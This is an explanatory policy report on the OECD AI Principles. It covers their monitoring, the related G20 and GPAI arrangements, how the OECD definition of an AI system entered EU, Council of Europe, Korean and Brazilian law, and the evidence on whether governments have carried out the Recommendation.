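The Council makes the OECD's Digital Policy Committee, rather than each government, formally responsible for reporting. Twice a year, the OECD invites a national contact point in each participating country to fill in a survey describing each AI policy, its budget and the groups it is meant to reach. The answers go into the policy database, which in January 2024 contained 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, according to the OECD's five-year review. The Adherents and the EU had supplied 850 of them.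 At least 23 jurisdictions that had not adhered supplied the other 170, so reporting policies does not show that a government is an Adherent.

The Recommendation provides for no fine, suspension or complaint procedure if an Adherent does nothing, so the refused farmer could not bring a case against her government at the OECD. The main consequence is that the government may have little to show when the committee next reports to the Council, which need not happen until May 2029.

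The review found that 41 of the 46 Adherents had a national AI strategy and three were preparing one, which left at least two with neither. The Recommendation doesn't strictly require a strategy, and the review attached no consequence to lacking one.

The OECD (2025) nevertheless maintains in its annual update on standards that governments implement its non-binding instruments to a high degree. It attributes this to the evidence behind the instruments, their adoption by consensus among members, and the support governments receive through toolkits and periodic reviews. This is the organisation's assessment of its own work, and the same document includes less favourable examples. The Council first recommended in 1979 that governments assess the environmental effects of large projects. A 2024 review found that most Adherents did so but that some still had "important implementation gaps", including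 in public participation. The update does not name those countries, which limits the reputational pressure on them.

The pressure could grow if the OECD publishes comparisons that journalists and opposition parties can easily use. It has designed an OECD.AI Index to measure national AI capabilities and track how far governments have implemented the Recommendation. It planned to release an interactive version in late 2026, according to a page on the OECD's contributions to UN work on AI.

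### Why candidates for OECD membership have more reason to align

A country that wants to join the OECD could delay its admission, as well as damage its reputation, by ignoring the Recommendation. Existing members must agree unanimously to admit a new one, so any member with doubts about the candidate would have a reason to delay.

The first six non-member Adherents, which adopted the Recommendation in 2019, have all become OECD members or candidates for membership. Colombia and Costa Rica have joined. Digital Watch's *OECD says governments need stronger delivery capacity for digital transformation* lists the other four, Argentina, Brazil, Peru and Romania, among eight candidates in 2026, along with Bulgaria, Croatia, Indonesia and Thailand.

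This pattern makes it hard to know how much those governments cared about the AI principles themselves. A government might accept them out of conviction, to help its membership bid, or for both reasons. Egypt, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Ukraine adhered later and are not on the list of candidates, so their adherence is better evidence that the principles have some appeal of their own. These governments may still have had other motives, such as attracting investors or gaining a voice in OECD discussions.

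Indonesia, with more than 280 million people, is by far the most populous of the eight candidates for OECD membership, and it has not adhered to the Recommendation. If it completes the membership process, it will become the first large Muslim-majority democracy in Asia to adhere.

### The G20 AI Principles

In June 2019, the leaders of China, India and Russia approved the G20 AI Principles, a text related to the OECD's principles. Many accounts mistakenly describe China, India or Russia as having endorsed the OECD's principles themselves.

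The G20's ministers for trade and the digital economy met in Tsukuba in early June that year, under Japan's chairmanship, and attached the G20 AI Principles to their joint statement. The annex repeats the substance of both sections of the Recommendation almost word for word, but leaves out the definitions, the invitation to adhere and the instructions to the OECD committee on monitoring. The ministers wrote that the G20 "supports" the five principles but only "takes note of" the five recommendations to governments.

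At the Osaka summit three weeks later, the leaders "welcomed" the G20 AI Principles and described them as non-binding. In diplomatic language, welcoming a document means expressing approval of it without promising to carry it out. The background note to the OECD's official text also uses "welcomed", but the OECD's five-year review uses "endorsed", which suggests a firmer commitment than the leaders made.

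The G20 then had 19 member countries and the EU. Thirteen of the countries were already Adherents to the OECD text. The other six, China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, were connected to the principles only through the G20 text. Saudi Arabia became an Adherent in 2025, but the other five are still connected only through the G20 text.

Their approval still has some value. The G20 works by consensus, so any of the six could have blocked the passage that asks AI actors to respect human rights and democratic values, and none did. But welcoming the text did not commit them to implement it, and the G20 did not set up a review of whether they had.

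The OECD revised its principles in May 2024, but the G20 still uses the 2019 text, which its leaders reaffirmed in New Delhi in 2023. The G20 version therefore lacks the new wording on disinformation, environmental sustainability and shutting down systems that behave in undesired ways. Chinese or Indian officials who cite the G20 AI Principles are citing an older, shorter text than the one that now applies to Adherents.

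### The Global Partnership on AI

Governments can also take part in the OECD's AI work through the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which Canada and France proposed. GPAI began in June 2020 with a secretariat at the OECD. It brings together experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society to work on practical AI projects.

By 2024 GPAI had 28 member countries and the EU. Many of these members also belonged to the OECD, and the two organisations had overlapping aims. At a summit in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July 2024, when India chaired GPAI, they announced that they would combine their work. The OECD says the new partnership aims to implement the human-centric and trustworthy AI "embodied in the OECD AI Principles".

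The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) had 44 member countries, made up of every OECD member plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The EU was also a member. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing the number of countries to 46. *Saudi Arabia joins global AI alliance* (Arab News, 2026) reports that the authority that handled the kingdom's adherence to the principles also led its entry to GPAI.

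GPAI's membership differs from the list of Adherents. India, Senegal and Serbia help put the principles into practice as GPAI members but are not confirmed Adherents. Egypt, Peru, Romania and Ukraine are Adherents but do not appear among GPAI's members.

The merger gave India and Senegal a place in the OECD's AI work, which matters because no Adherent comes from South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa. It also reduced the share of GPAI member countries from outside the OECD, from six of 28 (about one in five) to six of 44 (about one in seven). Malta and Saudi Arabia have since raised that share slightly, but both are high-income countries.

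### Countries outside all the major initiatives

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, covers participation in seven AI governance initiatives that were not limited to one region. They included the OECD and G20 principles, a GPAI declaration, a statement by G7 ministers, the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI convention, and declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States took part in all seven. Of the UN's 193 member states, 118 took part in none, most of them in the global South.

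The figure of 118 combines countries that are absent for different reasons. A country can't join the G7 or G20 simply by choosing to, and a host government decides whom to invite to a summit, but any government can adhere to the OECD Recommendation. The sample also leaves out UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which nearly every country has adopted. The count is therefore good evidence that a small group of rich countries takes part in most of the agreements, but weaker evidence that the OECD has excluded any country from its Recommendation.

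Okolo and Raji argue that "Global Majority" countries should help originate agreements, rather than only sign them after others have drafted them. They use the term for countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have been economically marginalised and whose people have been treated as racial minorities. They link nine such countries to the Recommendation: Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico as OECD members, and Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and, less certainly, Uruguay as non-member Adherents.

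Their own survey of other agreements offers mixed support. In April 2025, 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed an Africa Declaration on AI at a summit in Rwanda, while Egypt is the only member to have adopted the OECD text. African governments are willing to sign AI declarations at their own meetings. But Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped to negotiate the Council of Europe's convention, and none had signed it by July 2025. That convention is legally binding, which gives governments more reason to hesitate than a declaration would, regardless of who drafted it.

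Two newer UN initiatives could involve countries that have not adhered to the OECD principles. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all UN member states, and an independent scientific panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The OECD contributed to the consultations on the dialogue, and the panel's report drew on several OECD resources, including its policy observatory and AI incidents monitor. Governments that have never adhered to the principles may therefore still use OECD evidence in UN discussions.

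China has taken a different course by proposing its own organisation. In July 2026, Times of Oman's *Oman signs agreement to become founding member of Global AI Cooperation Organisation* (2026) reported 29 founding members. By November there were 38, of which China was the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). China will host the organisation, which it says will focus on practical partnerships and on building capacity in the global South.

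A government with few AI specialists may get more from that offer of training or equipment than from joining the OECD principles, especially as the principles come with a survey to fill in twice a year. Joining one body does not prevent a country from joining the other, so the Chinese initiative need not reduce the number of Adherents, but it gives governments that stayed outside the OECD text less reason to reconsider.

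### The position of the United States

The United States has supported the Recommendation under presidents of both parties. It adopted the text with the other OECD members in May 2019, during Donald Trump's first term. Michael Kratsios, then a White House technology adviser, spoke in favour of the principles at the OECD meeting in Paris. The United States also agreed to the May 2024 revision, when Joe Biden was president.

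The US attitude to international AI governance changed after Trump returned to office. In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which named the OECD, the UN, the G7 and the G20 among the bodies that had proposed frameworks for governing AI. The plan objected that too many of these efforts called for burdensome regulation or promoted cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that Chinese companies had influenced some of them. It told American officials to use their position in such bodies to argue for approaches that favour innovation and counter authoritarian influence. It did not single out the Recommendation or propose leaving the OECD.

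The plan ordered the government's standards agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on managing AI risks, an instruction that conflicts more directly with the current text of the principles. The additions that the United States had approved 14 months earlier include misinformation and environmental sustainability, and the principles have included diversity since 2019. The instruction does not forbid American companies from working on these issues, but it does not appear to promote them.

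In September 2025 Kratsios, by then the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Each government decides how to apply the Recommendation, so the United States can hold this position and remain an Adherent. The OECD's 2026 copy of the Recommendation still lists the country as a member of the organisation.

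The United States has continued to make AI agreements with smaller groups of countries. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the United States and eight partners agreed in November to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China. The accord is about economic security and has little to do with questions such as how a bank should treat a loan applicant.

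American policy matters to other Adherents because many of the largest AI developers are American. A small country can ask those companies to explain their systems or keep records, but it has less leverage if the US government regards such demands as burdensome. The OECD cannot enforce the principles, and because its members normally adopt Recommendations by mutual agreement, the United States could block any revision it dislikes.

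## How have the principles entered laws, national policies and company rules?

Lawmakers have copied the Recommendation's definition of an AI system more closely than any other part, and it appears almost word for word in EU law and in a European human rights treaty. Governments have used the five principles more loosely, to support strict laws in some countries and voluntary guidelines in others. Companies encounter the principles mainly through voluntary guidance. It is hard to tell how much of this the OECD caused, because governments were also borrowing from one another.

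### The definition of an AI system in law

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, rearranges the OECD's 2023 definition of an AI system but changes little of its wording. The OECD states in a separate closing sentence that AI systems vary in autonomy and adaptiveness. The EU moved both into the main sentence, so that an AI system "is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" (European Commission, *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions).

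The phrase about autonomy in the EU's AI Act comes from the OECD's 2019 text. The OECD dropped it in 2023 because readers might think it described a single system whose autonomy changes over time, but the EU kept it and gave it legal force. The European Commission treats autonomy as a necessary condition, so the Act doesn't cover a program that people control entirely by hand. Adaptiveness is optional because the definition uses the word "may". Little autonomy is required, so software that works out a farmer's score by itself meets the condition even if a loan officer types in the farmer's details.

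EU lawmakers also narrowed the definition in the Act's introductory text, where *Recital 12* excludes software that only follows "rules defined solely by natural persons". The European Commission's non-binding guidelines go further and exclude some systems that use established methods, such as logistic regression, to speed up or approximate mathematical optimisation. Lenders have used logistic regression in credit scoring for decades, so a bank might argue that its score is not AI. That argument might fail, because the guidelines also warn against applying the definition mechanically and the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use of AI.

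The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, stayed closer to the OECD's original definition of AI. Its Framework Convention on AI, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, keeps the OECD's two-sentence structure. The article *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* quotes the one change, from outputs that "can influence" an environment to outputs that "may influence" it, which is unlikely to matter in practice.

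The Council of Europe (2024) confirms in an explanatory report that the treaty's drafters took the definition from the OECD's version of 8 November 2023. They valued the expertise behind it and wanted countries to be able to use the same terms when applying several AI agreements. Countries that join the treaty may make the definition more precise in their own law but may not narrow it. For further detail, the drafters referred to the OECD's (2024) memorandum explaining the definition, which the European Commission also cites. But the report's account of what the definition excludes closely matches Recital 12 of the EU Act, so the drafters seem to have taken part of their interpretation from the EU.

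The two instruments share a definition of an AI system but differ in reach. The Convention concerns AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and it exempts national security and most research on unreleased systems. For private companies, each government may apply the treaty's principles directly or take "other appropriate measures", which can be voluntary. A bank's credit-scoring system could therefore be an AI system under the treaty without facing any new binding rule.

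Outside Europe, Korea's AI Basic Act and Brazil's AI bill use recognisable versions of the OECD text. The table compares the main phrases, with the Korean and Brazilian ones in translation.

| Text | Objectives | Outputs named | Environments | Autonomy and adaptiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Human-defined | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Real or virtual | Autonomy varies; no mention of adaptiveness |
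| OECD, 2023 | Explicit or implicit | The same, plus content | Physical or virtual | Both vary |
| EU AI Act | Explicit or implicit | The same, plus content | Physical or virtual | Autonomy required, adaptiveness optional |
| Council of Europe Convention | Explicit or implicit | The same, plus content | Physical or virtual | Both vary |
| Korea's AI Basic Act | Given | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Real and virtual | Both vary |
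| Brazil's bill, Senate version | Explicit or implicit | The same, plus content | Virtual, physical or real | Autonomy varies; no mention of adaptiveness |

Korea's lawmakers combined the OECD's older wording on outputs and "real" environments with its newer reference to adaptiveness. Brazil's senators used both "real" and "physical", although the OECD had replaced the first with the second. The two drafting teams are unlikely to have arrived at these combinations without using the OECD's text or one derived from it.

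Not every Adherent uses the OECD definition. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 covers "AI-related technology", which it describes as technology that replaces human abilities such as reasoning and judgement.

Copying the definition also commits a government to very little. It determines which systems a law covers, but it doesn't require anyone to be fair, explain a decision or keep records.

### Laws and policies built on the same principles

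The duties vary far more than the definitions. If the bank used its scoring software in several Adherent jurisdictions, its legal position would vary among them even though the five principles would be the same.

#### Binding rules in the EU and Korea

The EU Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some uses and requires high-risk systems, including most that score individuals' credit, to be checked before they go on the market and monitored afterwards. A credit-scoring company would need to manage risks, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. These duties resemble principles 1.2 to 1.5, but a regulator can enforce them with fines. Legal scholar Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* contrasts these binding rules with the guidelines and recommendations that regulators elsewhere had mostly issued.

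Detailed rules proved hard to introduce on time. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act less than two years after it entered into force. Technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers had expected. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the amendment postponed the dates for high-risk systems. The amendment also replaced the duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker duty to support their learning. It made the law stricter elsewhere, notably by banning AI systems intended to produce sexual images of real people without their consent.

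Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, lists loan screening as a "high-impact" use. Article 34 requires companies that provide such systems to manage risks, let people supervise the systems, keep documents and, as far as technically possible, explain the result and the main criteria behind it. The penalties are much lighter than the EU's. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government announced it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

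#### Existing regulators in the UK and Israel

In a 2023 white paper, the British government set out five non-binding principles for all sectors and left existing regulators to apply them, choosing not to begin with a general AI law. According to the OECD's five-year review, the British principles are based on the OECD's. They cover safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest a decision. The last of these is a single item within the OECD's principle 1.3. None of the five covers inclusive growth, the subject of the OECD's principle 1.1.

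Israel's 2022 draft policy also drew on the OECD principles. It proposed non-binding ethical principles and called for each sector to develop its own rules after assessing the risks, rather than having one law for the whole economy.

Under either policy, the farmer's protection would depend on the financial regulator and on older laws about lending, discrimination and data. That could work well for her, because a banking regulator knows how loans work. But she would gain little if the regulator had too few staff to examine the software, or if two regulators each left the product to the other.

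Governments can cite the Recommendation's preamble to support either relying on existing laws or passing new ones. In it, the Council noted that existing laws on consumer protection, privacy and competition already apply to AI, and that governments may need to assess whether some are still adequate.

#### Japan's promotion law

Japan's 2025 law on AI relies on planning and persuasion. It created a headquarters under the prime minister to direct national AI policy. It asks companies to co-operate with the government, which can investigate uses that harm people's rights and give advice, but it contains no fines. The bank could therefore receive official advice about its score, but any penalty would have to come from another law. Voluntary guidelines for business set out more detailed expectations.

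Korea and Japan have both told the OECD that its principles informed their policies, but they have not adopted the same kind of law.

#### Unfinished bills in Brazil and Canada

Brazil's bill 2338/2023 would create a supervisory authority, classify AI systems by risk and set rules on civil liability, which the OECD principles leave to national law. The Senate approved an amended version in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, which must also approve the bill before it can become law.

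Canada's government proposed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022. It would have focused on "high-impact" systems and required companies to reduce the risk of harm and bias. In a companion document, the government described the bill as aligned with the OECD principles, the EU's draft law and an American framework for managing AI risks. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when prorogation ended the parliamentary session. Canada has a voluntary code for companies that develop or manage advanced generative AI.

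### How the principles reach companies

The OECD offers two tools to help companies follow the five principles. One is a guide to preventing harm, and the other is a form on which companies publicly describe their practices.

#### The due diligence guidance of 2026

When ministers approved the revised Recommendation in May 2024, they also asked for practical advice on carrying it out. The OECD says an expert group of more than 100 people from governments, companies, unions and civil society did the preparatory work for this guidance. Two OECD committees approved it on 26 January 2026, and the OECD released it at the AI Impact Summit in India the following month. When introducing the guidance to businesses, the OECD said that all its members, 17 partner governments and the EU back it.

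The guidance combines the AI principles with an older OECD standard, the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which cover subjects such as labour rights and the environment. The guidance applies to suppliers of data, computing power and money, to companies that build or run AI systems, and to companies in any industry that use them. In the farm-lending example, an investor in the scoring company is a supplier, the scoring company is a builder and the bank is a user. The table takes one or two suggestions from each of the OECD's six steps and applies them to the bank.

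| Step | Suggestion in the guidance | What the bank could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Policies | Give senior managers responsibility and set thresholds for risk | Name a director who answers for the score |
| 2. Finding harm | Keep a register of AI systems and study the places where they operate | Ask whether local officials might demand phone records |
| 3. Preventing harm | Put conditions in contracts and leave a business partner only as a last resort | Require a test on records from a flooded district |
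| 4. Checking results | Monitor performance in conditions like those of real use | Compare scores with repayments each season |
| 5. Reporting | Publish what the system can do, its limits and unsuitable uses | Warn that the score does not predict harvests |
| 6. Putting harm right | Restore people, where possible, to the position they would have been in | Reassess wrongly refused farmers and consider compensation |

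The steps in the OECD's guidance are voluntary, and companies can scale them to their size and to the severity of the harm. A bank whose software poses little risk may deal with other dangers first. The OECD says a company's first obligation is to obey domestic law, and it warns against treating the guidance as a "blueprint for compliance".

For each step, the OECD lists related provisions in other texts, including the EU AI Act, Korea's Act and Japan's business guidelines. These lists help a company that works in several countries reuse its records, although the OECD does not treat the provisions as equivalent. The list for the final step, remedying harm, is shorter and has no provisions from the EU AI Act, Korea's Act or the American risk framework. The OECD considers other frameworks less thorough on remedies and on involving affected people, so its guidance could add most in those areas.

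A harmed person may also be able to complain to a National Contact Point. Governments that have signed up to the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises run these offices, which promote the Guidelines and can mediate disputes about companies' conduct. The refused farmer has no OECD procedure for complaining about her government, but she could complain about a multinational scoring company. The office would consider her complaint under the Guidelines, using the AI guidance as an aid, but it could not fine the company or order it to pay her.

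The guidance also describes pressure from investors, who contacted 44 large digital companies that had no public AI principles. By 2023, 14 more companies had announced principles, bringing the total to 47 of the 150 companies in a benchmark, or 31 percent. The OECD gives the investors some of the credit. The figures count companies that published AI principles of any kind, so they do not measure how many follow the OECD's.

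#### The Hiroshima reporting framework

In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 group of large democracies agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code builds on the OECD principles and contains 11 actions, such as testing for risks and reporting incidents. At the G7's request, the OECD created a form on which organisations explain how they carry out these actions, and the OECD publishes their answers.

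The form was launched in February 2025, and organisations published 25 reports that year. The organisations included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Japanese companies such as Fujitsu, NEC and SoftBank. Most of the best-known AI developers took part, but only a tiny fraction of all the companies that build or use AI did.

Version 2.0 followed in late May 2026. The OECD simplified the form to attract smaller companies, opened it to more kinds of business and updated it for AI agents. The new form combines tick-box answers with written explanations, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how each one carries it out. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, a November 2026 post, counts 31 reports submitted between June and September.

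Organisations submitted 25 reports in a year and then 31 in about four months, which suggests that the simpler form has not put them off. This increase is weak evidence of safer AI, because reporting is voluntary and organisations describe their own conduct. A developer can truthfully tick a box for testing even if its tests miss the most serious problems. The form's seven themes also cover some principles more directly than others. They include risk evaluation, security, transparency and incident management, but no heading mentions fairness. A company could report its work on fairness under "advancing human and global interests", but a question about refusal rates would be more useful to a reader comparing lenders.

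Companies that already comply with EU law can reuse some of their evidence when they fill in the form. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, a guest post by Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter, describes a comparison by the French safety organisation CeSIA. In that comparison, 80 percent of the questions in version 2.0 touch on requirements in the EU Act or its code for general-purpose AI, and 58 percent of those questions align strongly or partly. That is about 46 percent of all questions. The post calls the overlap substantial, but more than half of the questions align weakly or not at all. For these companies, the form adds publicity, because customers and rivals can read the answers.

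### Did the OECD cause these changes?

The OECD's five-year review concludes that the principles are a "significant and useful international reference" for national policy. Its supporting evidence varies widely in strength. Some lawmakers copied OECD wording, some governments cited the principles, and some wrote policies that merely contain similar ideas.

The Council of Europe's definition is the best-documented case of copying. Its wording matches the OECD's earlier version, and the drafters named the OECD as their source and explained why they chose it. But the OECD probably changed only the treaty's vocabulary, because the Council of Europe had been working towards an AI treaty since 2019 and would have needed a definition anyway.

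The EU Act is a less clear case, because its drafts contained several ideas before the OECD adopted them. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 borrowed "human-defined objectives" from the OECD's 2019 text, but it also listed "content" among the outputs, more than two years before the OECD did. In December 2022, EU governments proposed a definition in which a system "infers" how to achieve its objectives. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 added "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments". The OECD adopted all of these ideas in November 2023, in a sentence of its own. CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence* reported that the EU was expected to use the new definition, and EU negotiators agreed on their law in December 2023.

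The OECD therefore gave the EU a finished sentence, though much of it had already appeared in EU drafts. We can't tell from publication dates who thought of each phrase first, because many EU governments are also OECD members and officials could discuss the same ideas in both places. The OECD's clearer contribution was getting the United States, Japan and other non-EU members to accept the wording, which made it easier for the Council of Europe to use the same text.

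Citations are weaker evidence of influence. The British and Israeli officials who based their governments' principles on the OECD's have evidently read the text and consider it worth naming, but they might have written much the same policy without it. The companion document to Canada's bill named three models, any of which could have supplied the bill's focus on risk. A government may also cite an international standard to defend a choice it has already made.

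Similarity to the OECD principles is the weakest evidence of their influence. Korea's duty to explain results "as far as technically possible" is close to the OECD's "where feasible and useful", but Korean lawmakers could also have drawn on the EU Act, which the EU had adopted earlier in 2024. Some of the influence also ran from Japan to the OECD. The Japanese government proposed international AI principles to the G7 in 2016 and published its own "human-centric" ones in March 2019, two months before the Council adopted the Recommendation. National strategies that call for research and training also resemble the OECD's advice, but most governments would have called for both without it.

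The evidence of OECD influence would be stronger if a draft changed soon after the OECD acted, the drafters recorded their reasons, and the change had no other likely source. The Council of Europe's definition meets most of these conditions, but none of the cases above offers comparable evidence that the OECD caused a government to impose a particular duty on companies. A comparison with similar countries that had not adhered would also help. The OECD's claim would be more convincing if Adherents gave people a right to challenge automated decisions much more often than those countries did, and began to do so only after adhering.

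### The precedent of the 1980 Privacy Guidelines

Supporters of the AI principles often point to the OECD's Privacy Guidelines as proof that a non-binding text can shape law. The OECD adopted the guidelines in September 1980, also as a Recommendation. Their eight principles on personal data include collecting it fairly, stating the purpose, keeping it secure and letting people see and correct the data held about them.

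The OECD's privacy Guidelines did enter national law. The preamble to Australia's Privacy Act of 1988 mentions the OECD's recommendation and Australia's decision to take part in it. The full title of New Zealand's Privacy Act of 1993 included the aim of protecting privacy "in general accordance with" the OECD's text. Both laws turned principles like the OECD's into duties that people could enforce through complaints. These laws are better evidence of the OECD's influence than a shared definition, because they govern what organisations must do and the legislators named their source.

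But some countries had privacy laws before the Guidelines. Sweden passed a national data protection act in 1973, the United States passed a law for federal agencies in 1974, and West Germany and France followed before the end of the decade. The OECD's experts could therefore draw on rules that governments had already tried. In 2019, those drafting the AI principles had few comparable laws to learn from, which helps explain why they left so many details open.

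Binding European rules also make it hard to isolate the OECD's influence on privacy. The Council of Europe opened a data protection treaty for signature in January 1981, four months after the OECD adopted its privacy Guidelines. From 1995, EU law restricted transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection, which gave foreign governments a commercial reason to adopt European-style laws. The United States accepted the OECD Guidelines but went more than four decades without a general federal privacy law for companies. The Guidelines did not compel reluctant governments to legislate and were most useful to those that already wanted to.

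The privacy precedent partly holds for AI. Brazil's senators and Korea's lawmakers could take terms from the OECD, but the EU was the more obvious model for features that the five principles lack, such as legal categories of risk. Countries have less commercial reason to copy EU law on AI than they had on privacy. The EU AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, whatever the law at home, and it has no equivalent of the privacy rule that benefits a whole country if its protection is adequate. Copying EU AI law may make compliance simpler for a country's exporters, but it does not give them easier access to the EU market.

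## What are governments asked to do, and have they done it?

In Section 2 of the Recommendation, the Council asks governments to support AI research, widen access to data and computing power, create conditions for testing AI systems, train people and co-operate with other countries. Most Adherents have announced policies on these subjects. There is less evidence that they have carried out those policies, and hardly any that the policies have made AI systems safer or people better off.

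### The five recommendations

Parts of Section 2 are easy to satisfy. Governments "should consider" public investment in research, ways of sharing data, and controlled tests of AI systems. A government that considered a research fund and decided it couldn't afford one would have followed the recommendation. Other passages are firmer. For example, governments "should take steps" to ensure a fair transition for workers.

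#### 2.1 Investing in AI research and development

The Council recommends that governments consider long-term public investment in AI research and encourage private investment. The research should cover difficult technical problems as well as AI's social, legal and ethical effects. The Council also wants investment in open datasets that represent the population and respect privacy. In 2024 it added open science and open-source tools, whose code anyone can inspect and reuse. In the farm-lending example, the government might pay a university to study how drought distorts credit scores and publish anonymised repayment records so that others could check the results.

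France's National AI Research Programme allocated €445 million to AI research between 2018 and 2022, according to the OECD's five-year review. The review warns that figures for public spending on AI research are imprecise and hard to compare. For instance, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the US government's AI-related contracts and grants at about $20.4 billion between 2013 and 2024, but that total includes contracts that may have bought finished products instead of research. Private investment in American AI was $285.9 billion in 2025 alone, 14 times that total. Public money on this scale can't set the direction of the whole industry, but it can pay for work that companies have little reason to fund, such as the study of drought.

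#### 2.2 Fostering an inclusive AI-enabling ecosystem

The Council uses "ecosystem" to mean data, AI technologies, computing power, internet connections and ways of sharing knowledge. It asks governments to help develop these and give people access to them. The Council added the word "inclusive" in 2024 because the OECD wanted a wide range of users to have access, including researchers and start-ups. The Council also suggests that governments consider data trusts, through which people or organisations manage data together for a particular purpose. For example, a farmers' co-operative could put its members' phone and harvest records into a trust and decide which lenders may use them.

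Estonia has a language technology programme that runs from 2018 to 2027. Only about a million people speak Estonian, so large AI companies have little commercial reason to serve them well, and a public programme can fill the gap. Computing power is more expensive to provide. By January 2024, half of the Adherents, along with the EU, had reported policies on computing and research infrastructure, but the OECD found that few had worked out how much capacity they had and how much they needed. Canada and the United Kingdom were exceptions. Without such an assessment, a government may not know whether a new supercomputer meets its needs.

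#### 2.3 Shaping an enabling interoperable governance and policy environment

Governments should make it easier for trustworthy AI systems to move from the laboratory into use, and should adapt their rules where necessary. The Council suggests controlled testing environments, which regulators usually call sandboxes, where a company tries out a new product under an authority's supervision. For example, a bank might test an AI lending system on 500 farmers in one district while the financial regulator watched for unfair refusals, and expand only if the results were good.

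In 2022, Spain and the European Commission created a sandbox to test the future EU AI Act on real AI applications, the first pilot of its kind for the Act. The organisers wanted to see how well both the rules and the applications worked, and to propose changes or guidance.

The Council added two requests in 2024. Governments should use "outcome-based approaches", which set a result and leave companies some freedom over how to reach it. For example, a regulator could require the bank to answer every farmer's complaint within 30 days without telling it which software to use. Governments should also promote interoperable governance, so that countries' rules work together even if they differ. The software company could then reuse most of its safety documents when it entered a second market.

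#### 2.4 Building human capacity and preparing for labour market transformation

Under the Principles, governments should give people the skills to use AI. They should also support workers who lose their jobs to it with training, access to new jobs and, since 2024, social protection such as unemployment benefits. They should do this partly through talks with employers and unions, known as social dialogue. If the scoring software made half of the bank's loan officers redundant, the government should help them find other work.

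The United Kingdom has supported 2,500 Master's conversion courses in AI for applicants from other fields. Courses like these produce AI specialists but do little for a loan officer in her fifties. The OECD found that many of the Adherents' programmes were likewise for people who would build AI systems, and that countries still needed training for low-skilled workers. Efforts to track AI's effect on jobs and to help workers through the change appeared "limited to date".

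#### 2.5 International co-operation for trustworthy AI

Governments, including those of developing countries, should work together on the principles and share knowledge. They should also promote global technical standards, which specify in detail how to do tasks such as testing or documenting an AI system. In 2020, Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, whose aims include the safe and responsible use of AI.

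Under the last paragraph of recommendation 2.5, governments should develop internationally comparable indicators and "gather the evidence base to assess progress" in implementing the principles. A government that launches dozens of AI programmes but never evaluates them therefore falls short of a recommendation it accepted.

### What counts as implementation

Suppose a government announces a fund to retrain 5,000 bank employees. A press release or budget document is enough to prove the announcement. If colleges then run the courses and 3,200 people finish them, the government has carried out at least part of the policy.

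The effect depends on how many more of those people find new jobs than similar employees who never took a course. If 60 percent of the first group and 58 percent of the second found jobs, the programme achieved almost nothing, even though the minister could call it a success.

A regulator can open a sandbox where ten companies test AI products, yet those products may treat customers no better than competitors' products do. Reports on the Recommendation often use "implementation" to mean anything from publishing a strategy to changing how a bank treats a farmer, but most of their evidence concerns the publication of strategies.

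### The OECD's review of 2024

The main evidence in the OECD's five-year review is a count of 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, 850 of them from the Adherents and the EU. By January 2024, 41 Adherents had a national AI strategy, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017. Most of the strategies touched on all five recommendations, with research and skills among the top priorities.

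These totals average about 18 initiatives for each Adherent and seven for each of the other jurisdictions. Adherents would probably have had the higher average even if they had not adhered, because they are mostly rich countries with more money for AI programmes and more officials to report them.

Adherents had reported about 290 initiatives on research (2.1), 400 on the digital ecosystem (2.2) and more than 200 on skills and jobs (2.4). These figures already add up to more than 850, so the OECD must have counted some initiatives under several headings, and a single national strategy can appear under all of them.

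The OECD treats the number of initiatives as proof of the Adherents' commitment. For each of the ten principles and recommendations, it concludes in almost identical words that the evidence "indicates progress". This does little to help a government see where it is doing badly. The OECD adds a clear criticism only on recommendation 2.4, where it says governments need to do more to monitor AI's impact on jobs and to regulate its use at work.

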